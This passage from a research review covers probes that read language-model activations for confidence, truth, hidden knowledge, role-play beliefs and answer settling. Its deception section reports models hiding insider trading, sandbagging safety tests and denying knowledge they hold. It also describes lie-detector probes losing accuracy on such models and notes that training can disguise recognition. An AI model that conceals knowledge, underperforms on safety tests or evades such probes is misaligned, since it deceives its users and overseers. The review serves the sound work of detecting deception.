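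The rating and the decision also come from similar prompts, which open with the same sentence and contain the model's own earlier answer. Token probability instead comes from the run that produced the answer. This similarity between the prompts could explain some of the extra link between rating and decision.

The test is even weaker for reasoning models. Stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probability did in four of the seven conditions where Kumaran had both measures, so token probability was a poor stand-in for the evidence there.

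### Reading the decision just after the answer

Kumaran could also read activations from Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 3 27B, and did so at the first token after the answer. Kumaran and colleagues had found that a model stores the confidence it will later state at roughly this position. For each model, Kumaran used 2,000 SimpleQA questions to train two probes, one for the later decision and one for correctness. The Gemma 4 probes are the two described earlier.

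| | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for the later decision | 0.94 (layer 38) | 0.95 (layer 32) |
| AUROC for correctness | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Cosine similarity between the two directions | −0.01 | −0.025 |

The activations held information about the decision that the confidence scores lacked. In Gemma 4, combining two forms of stated confidence with token probability predicted the decision with an AUROC of about 0.82, which is 0.12 below the probe's. For Gemma 3, Kumaran reports 0.65 for this combined baseline but elsewhere reports 0.79 for stated confidence alone on the same questions. The probe's advantage in Gemma 3 is therefore probably closer to 0.16 than to 0.30.

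The two directions are nearly at right angles in Gemma 4, which is unsurprising because its decisions to withdraw answers had little to do with correctness. It withdrew 16.9% of its wrong answers and 14.1% of its right ones. Gemma 3 is a better test because its decisions were more closely related to correctness. It withdrew 75% of its wrong answers and 62% of its right ones, and its two directions were still almost at right angles.

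Along the decision direction, Gemma 4's answers formed two distinct clusters. The smaller one held 15.7% of the answers, close to the 15.3% that the model later withdrew. Kumaran interprets this as a nearly all-or-nothing commit signal that exists before anyone asks the model to decide. (Kumaran scored the probes on held-out cases but doesn't mention doing so for the clusters, so memorized training cases may exaggerate the split.)

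The smaller cluster looks more like a group of answers that the model will withdraw if pushed than a group it has already decided to withdraw. Under the neutral prompt, which left out the warning, Gemma 4 withdrew only 3.3% of its answers. It kept at least three quarters of the answers it had withdrawn under the warning, even though the activations were the same in both cases because they come from before either prompt.

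To find out when the signal appears, Kumaran also trained probes on the last token of the question. These probes reached an AUROC of 0.68 for the decision and 0.53 for correctness, and Kumaran concludes that the decision signal emerges largely after the model has answered. But this token comes before the answer options as well as the answer, so some of the increase could come from the model processing the options.

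Much of the signal seems to exist before the model answers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, the researchers read Gemma 3's activations after the options but just before the answer. The activations predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.77, even after the researchers removed everything that stated confidence and token probability could explain. The task was slightly different, with abstention as a fifth option.

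### Steering the decision to withdraw

Kumaran next tested whether Gemma 4 uses this information. To get a steering direction, Kumaran averaged the activations just after the answer for 100 answers with high stated confidence and subtracted the average for 100 with low stated confidence. A second direction, built the same way from token probability, overlapped with the first (cosine similarity of 0.35 to 0.48 in the relevant layers), so steering with the first would also have moved the model along the second.

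To isolate what is specific to stated confidence, Kumaran subtracted the overlap. If *v* is the stated-confidence direction and *u* is the token-probability direction scaled to length 1, the remaining part is

v − (v·u)u

With u = (1, 0) and v = (0.4, 0.9), for example, this leaves (0, 0.9), which is at right angles to *u*.

Kumaran tested this remainder on 200 other questions by adding it to the activations, at 12% of their size, while the model was choosing between committing and abstaining. Pushing towards low confidence made the model abstain more often, while pushing towards high confidence made it abstain slightly less, perhaps because it rarely abstained to begin with. The part specific to token probability also changed how often the model abstained, so the decision depends on both that part and the remainder.

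The experiment shows that the decision is sensitive to a direction found just after the answer, but not that the activation there normally causes the decision, because Kumaran applied the steering later, at the last token of the second-phase prompt. A more direct test would change the activation right after the answer, leave the later prompt alone, and see whether the model keeps its answer. Kumaran compared steering with no steering, and a random direction of the same size would have been a useful additional control. However, the two pushes had opposite effects, which makes general disruption a less likely explanation.

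Kumaran ran this test only on Gemma 4. In Gemma 3 the two directions were much more similar (a cosine of about 0.80), which would have made the remainders harder to interpret. All the activation evidence comes from two related Google models answering multiple-choice questions without reasoning.

### Stakes, wording and other reasons to decline

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tests whether models abstain more when the penalty for wrong answers rises, as they would if they followed the formula at the start of this section. The prompt states the penalty, which is raised from 0 to 100. Under the formula, the confidence needed to answer would rise from 0 to 99%, but on Humanity's Last Exam the models' abstention rates barely changed. At high penalties, they would have lost far less by abstaining whenever their stated confidence was too low, so their stated confidence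 was useful information that they didn't act on.

Models respond better when the prompt gives them the threshold directly. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports that GPT-4o, told to answer only above a certain confidence, abstained more as that threshold rose. It was also too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only 46%. Wording that doesn't mention consequences can matter just as much. In Kumaran's experiment, dropping the warning cut GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA from 72% to 35%. A probe trained on decisions made under one prompt may therefore give badly wrong probabilities under another, even if it still ranks the answers well.

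Models also decline for reasons unrelated to whether an answer is right. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) compared three such situations in Qwen3-4B: ambiguous questions, questions about things the model can't know, and harmful requests. They used pairs of prompts that differ only in the part that should make the model decline. In one pair, the first prompt asks when "the film *Casino Royale*" came out, which is ambiguous, and the second asks the same about "the 2006 film *Casino Royale*". For each situation, they averaged the difference in activations over 64 pairs.

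Adding any of the three directions in the middle layers made the model decline more questions it could have answered. Subtracting them made it answer more questions it should have declined. Random directions had no effect. Steering with the direction for one situation also changed behaviour in the others, which Itai and colleagues take as a sign that the three directions share a component.

A probe for readiness to commit could be detecting this general tendency to decline. Running Kumaran's decision probe on harmful or ambiguous requests would show how much of its signal is specific to doubt about an answer.

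## What a model represents as true and what it says

A model can stick to an answer while its activations contain information that the answer is wrong. This is clearest when someone has told the model to give wrong answers or play a character. Saying that such a model knows better than it says could mean several things.

### Information, belief and assertion

Suppose a user tells a model to play a flat-earther, and it writes "The Earth is flat". This sentence is an assertion. If a probe can classify the sentence as false from the activations, the activations contain decodable information about its truth. A belief, in the sense that helps predict behaviour, is information the model also acts on. If the same model treats the Earth as a globe when planning a flight from Sydney to Santiago, it is acting on the belief that the Earth is round.

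For "the model knows better than it says" to be true, the activations must favour the right answer over the one the model gives. The probe must be detecting truth rather than something that usually accompanies it, such as how probable a sentence is. The model must also use this information, not merely contain it.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for a belief-like representation. It should be accurate on questions that the model ought to get right. It should be coherent, so that "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" get opposite readings. It should be uniform, so that the same probe works for statements about cities and about arithmetic. Finally, the model should use it to produce its output. A representation can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree.

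Researchers can also look for beliefs in behaviour alone. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) credits a model with a belief when its answers to related questions agree. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin, 2026) infers a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and tests whether it predicts the model's responses to new prompts. The measure was useful for describing highly capable models. However, Smith and Chughtai (2025) argue that the evidence may not be enough to determine what current models believe. The sleeper agents mentioned earlier, for instance, could be deceiving their users strategically or just showing a conditioned reflex.

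### Finding truth without labels

Truth probes usually learn from statements that people have labelled true or false. Nobody can supply such labels where the answer is unknown, and the labels record what people think, which may differ from what the model represents. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search (CCS):

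1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Save the activation for each text. From each "Yes" activation, subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the probe could simply detect the last word.
3. Use a probe of the usual form, σ(w·h + b), to turn the two activations into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that "Yes" and "No" are true.
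4. Find the weights *w* and constant *b* that minimize the average of this loss over all questions:

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could make this term zero by always giving 0.5, so the second term pushes the smaller probability towards zero. If p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The probe's final probability for "Yes" is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.85 in this example.

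No labels are necessary because "Yes" and "No" can't both be right, regardless of which one is. However, the loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers, after a correction for bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was early evidence that a model's activations can favour the right answer when its output doesn't.

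### Other features that fit equally well

But truth isn't the only property with this structure. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can achieve a perfect CCS loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, suppose *h* is 1 for questions with an even number of letters and 0 for the rest, and a probe outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero, even though the probe's answers depend only on the letter count and not on what is true.

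The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments. In one, the model had to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. On Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, the accuracy of CCS on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as chance. Many of the probes had instead learned to predict the random word, some with 100% accuracy.

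In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character named Alice, described as an expert. CCS then predicted Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was positive. With a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was equally clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

This objection is serious because language models routinely represent what authors and characters think. A character's opinions can be as consistent as the truth, so stricter consistency tests won't necessarily separate the two. The property "believed by most Westerners", an example from Herrmann and Levinstein, would also pass these tests.

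Labelled training data helps only partly. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested both CCS and Azaria and Mitchell's labelled classifiers, and neither generalized well. The classifiers' training data contained no negated sentences. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%.

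### Answers that a probe ranks first and the model never writes

CCS asks whether a single statement is true. A stronger test is whether a model's activations can pick out the right answer to a question from many plausible ones. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) provided early evidence by using a probe to choose among 30 answers that the model had generated. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned the idea into a definition. For each question, they pair every right answer with every wrong one and compute

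K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher ÷ all pairs

The score can be external, using only the model's output probabilities, or internal, such as a probe's output. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a higher average K than the best external one, by a statistically significant margin.

For example, the researchers asked Gemma 2 9B which company made the Volvo B58, a bus. The question is tricky because BMW makes an engine called the B58. Pairing each of two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") with each of four wrong ones gave eight pairs. The probability of generating each answer ranked the right one higher in three pairs. Asking the model whether each answer was true, and using the probability of "True" as the score, ranked the right one higher in five. The probe ranked it higher in all eight.

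Gekhman and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The probe's K was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. Llama's gap was small largely because the "True" score already worked well, so asking Llama to check an answer could recover much of what it failed to generate.

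On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers therefore raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had been added to the candidates whenever it was missing.

The comparison favours the probe somewhat, since it was trained on labelled answers to the same four kinds of question and the external scores were not. It also doesn't show whether the model uses the information. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, tested this with a method modelled on police interviews, in which a suspect may react more strongly to a true detail of the crime than to invented ones. On multiple-choice questions that a model could answer, Dingeto took the activation at the end of each option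 and subtracted the average for the wrong options from that for the right one. The average of these differences over many questions is a "recognition direction". Dingeto treats the option furthest along this direction as the one the model recognizes.

Dingeto then told eight models to give wrong answers. The method recovered the right option 70 to 87% of the time, compared with 28 to 40% on questions the models couldn't answer and the 25% expected from guessing. Adding the direction to the activations of a wrong option made Gemma 2 9B choose that option in 18.9% of cases, against 0.5% for random directions, so the model uses the direction, though the effect is modest. After "unlearning", which is training meant to remove specific knowledge, recognition on that subject dropped to the level of questions the model had never been able to answer. The method can therefore help distinguish a model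 that is hiding an answer from one that has lost it, although training a model to disguise its recognition can defeat the method.

### Does a model in character believe its lines?

Role-play is harder to interpret because "what the model believes" could refer to the character's beliefs or to those of the assistant that the model normally plays. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, studied this with ten historical figures, including Darwin and Aristotle, and five invented characters typical of their eras. For each character, they wrote false statements that the character would have accepted, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves, and others on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

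They put Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B into character in four ways:

- a prompt describing the character
- a series of biographical questions and answers placed in the prompt
- fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character
- Open Character Training, a longer procedure that trains the model on a written description of the character's outlook and then on self-descriptions in character

For comparison, they also trained models on bad medical advice to produce "emergent misalignment", in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model broadly harmful.

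The researchers trained truth probes on 800 true and 800 false statements and rescaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. Because fine-tuning can change the direction that separates true from false, each fine-tuned model got its own probe. In a separate test, they put a false claim in the model's mouth and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. These are the results for Llama:

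| Training | Shift of false claims towards "true" | Claims defended | Later answers consistent with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

(The claims in the last row are different ones. The shift is for statements that deny historical atrocities or praise those responsible, while the other two figures cover a wider range of falsehoods.)

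Prompted characters resembled the fine-tuned ones. With only a prompt, the model identified itself as the character in every test, but it still represented claims the character would have accepted as closer to "false" than to "true". Those claims scored higher than claims the character would have rejected, by about as much as after fine-tuning. Even the fine-tuned models often withdrew a claim while continuing to speak as the character. For the most part, prompting and light fine-tuning changed what the model said but not what it represented as true. Open Character Training went further, and also made Llama deny modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model.

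Sturgeon and colleagues put the statements in the user's turn, so the probes were reading claims the model had not made itself. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer questions as characters with false beliefs, such as flat-earthers and medieval physicians. They then tested whether earlier truth and deception probes could tell these answers from the models' normal ones. On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the probes did so with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94.

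But the false answers always followed a character prompt and the true ones never did, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. When the researchers put both kinds of answer after the same character prompt, the AUROC of one probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33 and that of another from 0.86 to 0.44. In a further test, they asked the model to put the answer to a sum in square brackets, then compared a right answer in the wrong brackets, "(13)", with a wrong answer in the right ones, "[11]". All but one of the earlier probes tended to rank the wrong answer higher, with AUROCs of 0.03 to 0.39. This suggests that the scores in the first test fell because the probes were detecting obedience to instructions more than truth.

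Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on simple facts and on questions whose prompts required the wrong answer. When the correct and wrong answers followed the same character prompt, the probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.976 on Llama and at least 0.90 on two Gemma models. The activations therefore still contain information about the facts during this kind of role-play, as Sturgeon and colleagues found, but a probe needs the right training data to isolate it.

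A truth probe's readings can reverse over a long conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a truth probe on Gemma 3 27B. They included examples in which the prompt declared an "opposite day", so that the probe's readings would not merely follow instructions. They then fed the model a scripted conversation in which it came to describe itself as a god and praise the power of chakras. Readings for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but those for questions about chakras reversed, with false answers scoring as more factual than true ones. When the model played both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, the readings switched back and forth with the role. A science-fiction story changed the readings much less.

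Lampinen and colleagues interpret the reversals as role-play rather than lasting changes of belief, and the switching back and forth supports this interpretation. Von Klinski and colleagues' probe worked on the same Gemma model, but only in single exchanges, so it might also fail in conversations like these. The reversals matter to anyone relying on a truth probe, whatever their cause, because the probe would label false statements as true on exactly the topic where the model had gone wrong.

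### Deception probes on newer models

Deception probes are meant to detect when a model is misleading someone. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained several on Llama 3.3 70B and tested them on cases where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests, according to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026). The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. The team also reported that the probes caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a mistake in the code that set the alarm threshold. The mistake doesn't affect the AUROC, but the corrected detection rate is 73.2%.

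Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, also tested lie detectors on 31 newer and older models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When a prompt told the models to lie, detection improved as the models became more capable. The researchers then trained 13 versions of two recent Qwen models to hide something, and used their chains of thought to check that they represented the truth. One version treated the user as a woman and used feminine forms when translating into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

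On these models, the Apollo-style probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a probe catches and the share of honest answers it passes, so guessing would score about 0.5. A new probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers the question "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75, so some of the loss came from thresholds that no longer fitted. Another language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected cases where the chain of thought revealed the belief.

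Even a perfect detector of false statements would miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models can reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) describes a second problem. Safety probes rely on a conflict between what a model represents and what it says, and a model that has come to accept a harmful claim has no such conflict. The misaligned models in the role-play study had moved some way toward accepting such claims.

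### Why a truth reading doesn't show firmness

A truth probe learns from labels with only two values. "Paris is in France" and an obscure fact that the model would give up at the first objection get the same label, so the training doesn't teach the probe to tell them apart. CCS training even discourages the distinction, because its loss penalizes intermediate probabilities. If a model were 60% sure of "Yes", the accurate readings p⁺ = 0.6 and p⁻ = 0.4 would have a loss of 0.16, while 1 and 0 would have none.

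The size of a probe's output also depends on how the researcher trained it. Suppose *w·h + b* is 1 for some statement, which gives a probability of 0.73. If a weaker penalty on large weights doubled *w* and *b*, the same activation would give 0.88. The chat format shifts the scores too, so Sturgeon and colleagues compare scores between groups of statements rather than interpreting them individually.

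Sturgeon and colleagues found a weak relation between truth scores and firmness in the role-playing models. Within a character, the correlation between a claim's score and whether the model defended it was 0.21, so the score explained about 4% of the variation. The models defended about 7% of claims with scores one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation above.

The misaligned Llama model defended 56% of the false claims in the test but only 35% of the true statements it had asserted. A measure of firmness based on truth scores would have predicted the opposite. To read firmness from activations, a researcher would have to train the probe on what the model does when someone challenges it.

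## The point at which an answer stops changing

A model's most probable answer may change several times as it reasons. The settling point is where that answer stops changing. Researchers can locate this point without a probe, because the model's output probabilities show which answer is most probable at any moment.

### Log-odds, onset and lead

Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B simple yes-or-no questions, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even. The model had to fill in a five-line template ending in "Verdict: yes" or "Verdict: no". At every token before the verdict, the researchers computed how probable each ending would be if the model wrote it next, and compared the two:

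δ = log P("Verdict: yes") − log P("Verdict: no")

Early in the template, both endings are very unlikely because the model still has other lines to write, but δ depends only on the ratio of their probabilities. If "yes" has a probability of 0.0003 and "no" has 0.0001, then δ = log 3 ≈ 1.1. The sigmoid function converts this to σ(1.1) ≈ 0.75, which is the "yes" share of their combined probability. A positive δ means that "yes" is more likely, and a negative δ means that "no" is.

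The answer onset is the first token at which a simple program can identify the verdict from the text. The commitment time is the first token before the onset at which the model favours its eventual answer by a margin of at least 2 (a share of about 88%) and after which the favoured answer doesn't change before the onset. This is a settling point with a minimum margin added. The lead is the number of tokens between the commitment time and the onset.

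In this invented example, the model writes "yes" at token 8:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ | 2.5 | −1.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 4.0 | "yes" |
| Share for "yes" | 92% | 23% | 69% | 83% | 96% | 86% | 98% | |

Token 1 has a large enough margin but doesn't count, because the model favours "no" at token 2. From token 3 onwards it always favours "yes", and within that run the margin first exceeds 2 at token 5. The commitment time is therefore token 5, and the lead is three tokens. The dip at token 6 doesn't change this, because the model still favours "yes".

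Stopping the model partway and restarting it from there would not show when its answer stopped changing. Qwen3-4B always picked the most probable token in these experiments, so a restart from any token would reproduce the rest of the response exactly. In the example, even a restart from token 2, where the model favours "no", would end in "yes". The answer would therefore look settled from the beginning, however often δ had changed sign.

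### How early Qwen3-4B settles

Zhang and colleagues used three versions of the question about even sums and one question about which of two sums is larger. They later repeated the experiment with stricter templates designed so that the program could always find the verdict.

| Version | Mean onset (tokens) | Mean lead (tokens) | Mean lead, stricter templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sum even? | 43 | 17.4 | 3.5 |
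| Same question, reworded prompt | 54 | 19.7 | 4.7 |
| Same question, answer "affirmative" or "negative" | 41 | 17.2 | 4.2 |
| Is the first sum larger? | 37 | 31.1 | 13.7 |

The model settled before the verdict in all but two of the 352 responses in the main experiment. A minority of very early cases raised the mean leads, and the median lead for the three questions about even sums was only 9 or 10 tokens.

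The template also shortens the lead over a human reader. Its fourth line must state whether the sum is even or odd, so a person could work out the verdict several tokens before the program detects it. With the stricter templates, a lead of 3.5 tokens may be little more than the distance between that line and the verdict. The experiment shows that δ settles before the verdict, but a reader may already be able to infer the answer from the text by then.

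The model made mistakes only on the comparison of sums. Of its ten wrong responses, eight had settled on the wrong answer before the verdict and two never settled. The eight were less steady than the correct responses: the favoured answer changed 5.5 times on average, compared with 0.7 times for correct responses, and the final margin was 6.2, compared with 13.8. Eight cases are too few to show that an unsteady δ is a useful sign of error.

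The researchers also trained linear probes to predict δ from the activations at layer 21. When the training and test responses had the same format, the predictions correlated with the true values at 0.93 to 0.96. A probe trained on the other formats and tested on the reworded prompt reached only 0.44, and one that read several layers reached 0.38. Training on all the formats together raised the layer-21 result to 0.95. The activations therefore contained the information in each format, but a direction learned in one format didn't reliably work in another.

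Because δ tends to grow towards the end of the template, a probe could predict it partly by detecting the position in the response. To check this, Zhang and colleagues compressed the activations into two small sets of numbers. One set predicted δ better and the other predicted position better, so position isn't the whole explanation.

Steering had little effect. The strongest push along a probe's direction moved δ by an average of 0.12, compared with an average margin of about 2.6, and changed none of the final answers.

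### Cutting the reasoning short

Most reasoning doesn't follow a template or end in "yes" or "no". For longer responses, researchers cut the reasoning off partway through and make the model answer immediately. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 and found that cutting early often left the answer unchanged, especially in larger models, according to *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026).

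Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, turned this into a way of finding where an answer forms:

1. Let the model finish its reasoning, then split the reasoning into sentences.
2. Cut it after each sentence. Add the marker that ends the reasoning and the words "Therefore, the final answer is", and record the answer the model gives.
3. Take the probability of the answer's first token as the confidence at that cut, *pᵢ*.
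4. Find the sentence with the largest rise in confidence, pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁. This is the "commitment boundary".

Suppose the confidence is 0.10 with no reasoning and 0.15, 0.20, 0.85 and 0.90 after the first four sentences. The largest rise, 0.65, comes with the third sentence, so that is the boundary.

In these experiments, confidence after the boundary always stayed above the halfway mark between its starting and final levels. This wasn't guaranteed, because a model could still change its answer after the largest rise. The rise was also usually abrupt. In 3,119 responses by OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

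The researchers tested three models on mathematics, logic puzzles and science questions. In Google's Gemma 4 26B, the boundary came after an average of 13 to 23% of the reasoning, depending on the dataset. In gpt-oss-20b, it came after 43 to 68%. For Qwen3-14B, stopping when a probe detected the boundary would have shortened a typical response to MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, by about 48%. The probe usually detected the boundary late, so the boundary probably falls well within the first half.

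Other studies also find that models do a lot of reasoning after their answer last changes. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every sentence of Qwen3-4B's reasoning. The answer changed in only 32% of cases, and the model wrote an average of 760 tokens after the final change. In *Concise-9B*, Lorup (2026) forced an answer from Qwen3.5-9B every 2,048 tokens. On two large sets of problems, 54% and 64% of the reasoning came after the point from which every forced answer matched the final one.

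Scalena and colleagues conclude that the position of the boundary depends mainly on the model. Task difficulty also matters. *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (Liu and Wang, 2025) tested one 32-billion-parameter model on five datasets. On general-knowledge questions, the model's answer most often settled almost immediately. On MATH-500, it most often settled about 80% of the way through its reasoning, and on harder mathematics and science questions, about 90%.

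### Do the later steps do nothing?

Scalena and colleagues call the reasoning after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning that it accompanies the answer without influencing it. They tested this on problems from AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, by changing some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning by up to 5 in either direction and then forcing an answer. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, 61% of answers stayed the same, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it.

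At 50%, the figures were 27% and 72%. Damage after the boundary therefore changed 28% of the answers, so the model did not ignore that text. The later text may still be redundant when undamaged, because a model can read a correct check of its answer without changing that answer.

The two conditions differed in more than the position of the changed numbers. When the researchers changed numbers before the boundary, they also removed everything after it, so the model had no later steps in which to notice an error. When they changed numbers after the boundary, the original calculation stayed intact. This difference could explain part of the gap between 61% and 95%.

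The study kept only responses in which reasoning had helped, meaning that the model was wrong without it and that reasoning raised its confidence in the right answer by at least 0.5. Confidence therefore rises substantially somewhere in every response studied. This selection leaves out questions that the model could answer immediately, where nearly all the reasoning might be redundant, and cases where the model started with the right answer and reasoned its way to a wrong one.

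Further reasoning sometimes turns a right answer into a wrong one. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, took points where a forced answer was right and checked forced answers from later in the same response. Between 1% and 21% of the later answers were wrong, depending on the model and task. In its reasoning on one question, gpt-oss-20b first identified two options as correct, then raised a possible exception involving trade secrets and dropped one. Its forced answers became less accurate and did not recover.

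Some of these reversals come from randomness in how the model samples its answers. Nguyen and colleagues sampled eight answers at each of many randomly chosen points and estimated how many reversals chance alone would produce. The average drop in accuracy between earlier and later points was 1.2 percentage points larger than chance would explain. This effect is small on average, but it reached 3.6 points for gpt-oss-20b on questions about popular misconceptions.

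A right answer can also disappear and return during reasoning. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) had three versions of Olmo-3-7B add four- and six-digit numbers. The models could often give the correct sum before any reasoning, did worse when interrupted partway and made to answer, and recovered near the end. Halfway through the reasoning, at most 19% of responses had reached a point after which every forced answer was right. At 80% of the way through, at most 44% had. Dalton's measure is stricter than the others because a response that settles on a wrong sum never counts as settled.

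Dalton suggests that the interruptions may cause part of the dip. A model cut off in the middle of a column of digits may output a partial result even though its activations contain enough information for the full sum. Forcing an answer is an intervention that shows what the model would output if it had to answer at that moment, and sometimes it doesn't stop the reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues found signs of continued reasoning, such as the word "wait", in nearly half of the answers they forced early from Qwen3.5-4B, but in almost none from gpt-oss-20b.

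A model can also compute its answer through the steps it writes. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) tested this in Qwen3-4B by replacing the activations at a written intermediate step with activations representing a different result. The final answer changed to match that result in about 78% of cases, compared with 9 to 13% for replacements at random positions.

Later steps often don't change a settled answer, but they can if they introduce an error or a new doubt. Scalena and colleagues add that these steps might also have uses that forced answers don't reveal, such as helping the model with follow-up questions.

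### Finding the point while the model is still writing

Commitment time and the commitment boundary can be identified only once the response is complete. Commitment time depends on what the final answer is and on the answer not changing later, and the commitment boundary depends on which rise in confidence is the largest. Someone watching a response as the model writes it needs a separate rule for deciding that the answer has settled.

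Zhang and colleagues tried a simple rule under which the answer counts as settled when the margin reaches 2 and the model has favoured the same answer at the last three tokens. On the three questions about even sums, the answer favoured at that point matched the eventual answer only 51 to 52% of the time, about as often as a coin flip. The rule's conditions were met near the start of the response, and the favoured answer often changed afterwards. On the comparison of sums, where the favoured answer changed less often, the rule was right 95% of the time.

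Rules tuned separately for each of the stricter templates were right in 89 to 100% of new responses, on average 6 to 18 tokens before the verdict. However, each rule could be applied only after a minimum share of the response was complete, ranging from 35 to 75% across the rules. It is easy to judge how complete a response is in a five-line template, but not in open-ended reasoning.

Agreement between forced answers is also an unreliable rule for when to stop reasoning. Liu and Wang stopped the reasoning once a fixed number of consecutive sentences had produced the same answer. The 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 91% to 55% on MATH-500, and from 73% to 13% on AIME 2024. Lorup checked only every 2,048 tokens and required three matching answers, and Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell by 2.4 to 9.2 percentage points. Short runs of agreement can mislead because a model may repeat a wrong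 guess for several sentences before it has done the necessary reasoning.

The opposite problem is a change that soon reverses. Datta and colleagues found about three of these per response on multiple-choice and numerical questions. They propose accepting a new answer only after it has lasted for a set number of sentences. This filters out brief changes, and it works during the response because it uses only past sentences. However, it also delays the detection of genuine changes.

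With probes, researchers don't have to force an answer after every sentence. Scalena and colleagues trained attention probes, which combine activations from several recent sentences, to detect whether the model had no clear answer yet, a temporary guess or its final answer. They treated two "final answer" readings in a row as a sign that the model had passed the boundary. They trained the probes on MATH-500 responses and tested them on new MATH-500 responses and three other datasets.

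| Model and test data | Detected | Fired too early | Missed | Median delay (share of reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, MATH-500 | 92% | 6% | 0% | 9% |
| gpt-oss-20b, other datasets | 69–97% | 3–20% | 0% | 3–23% |
| Gemma 4 26B, MATH-500 | 62% | 16% | 25% | 30% |
| Gemma 4 26B, other datasets | 98–99% | 0% | 1–2% | 25–36% |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 98% | 2% | 0% | 19% |
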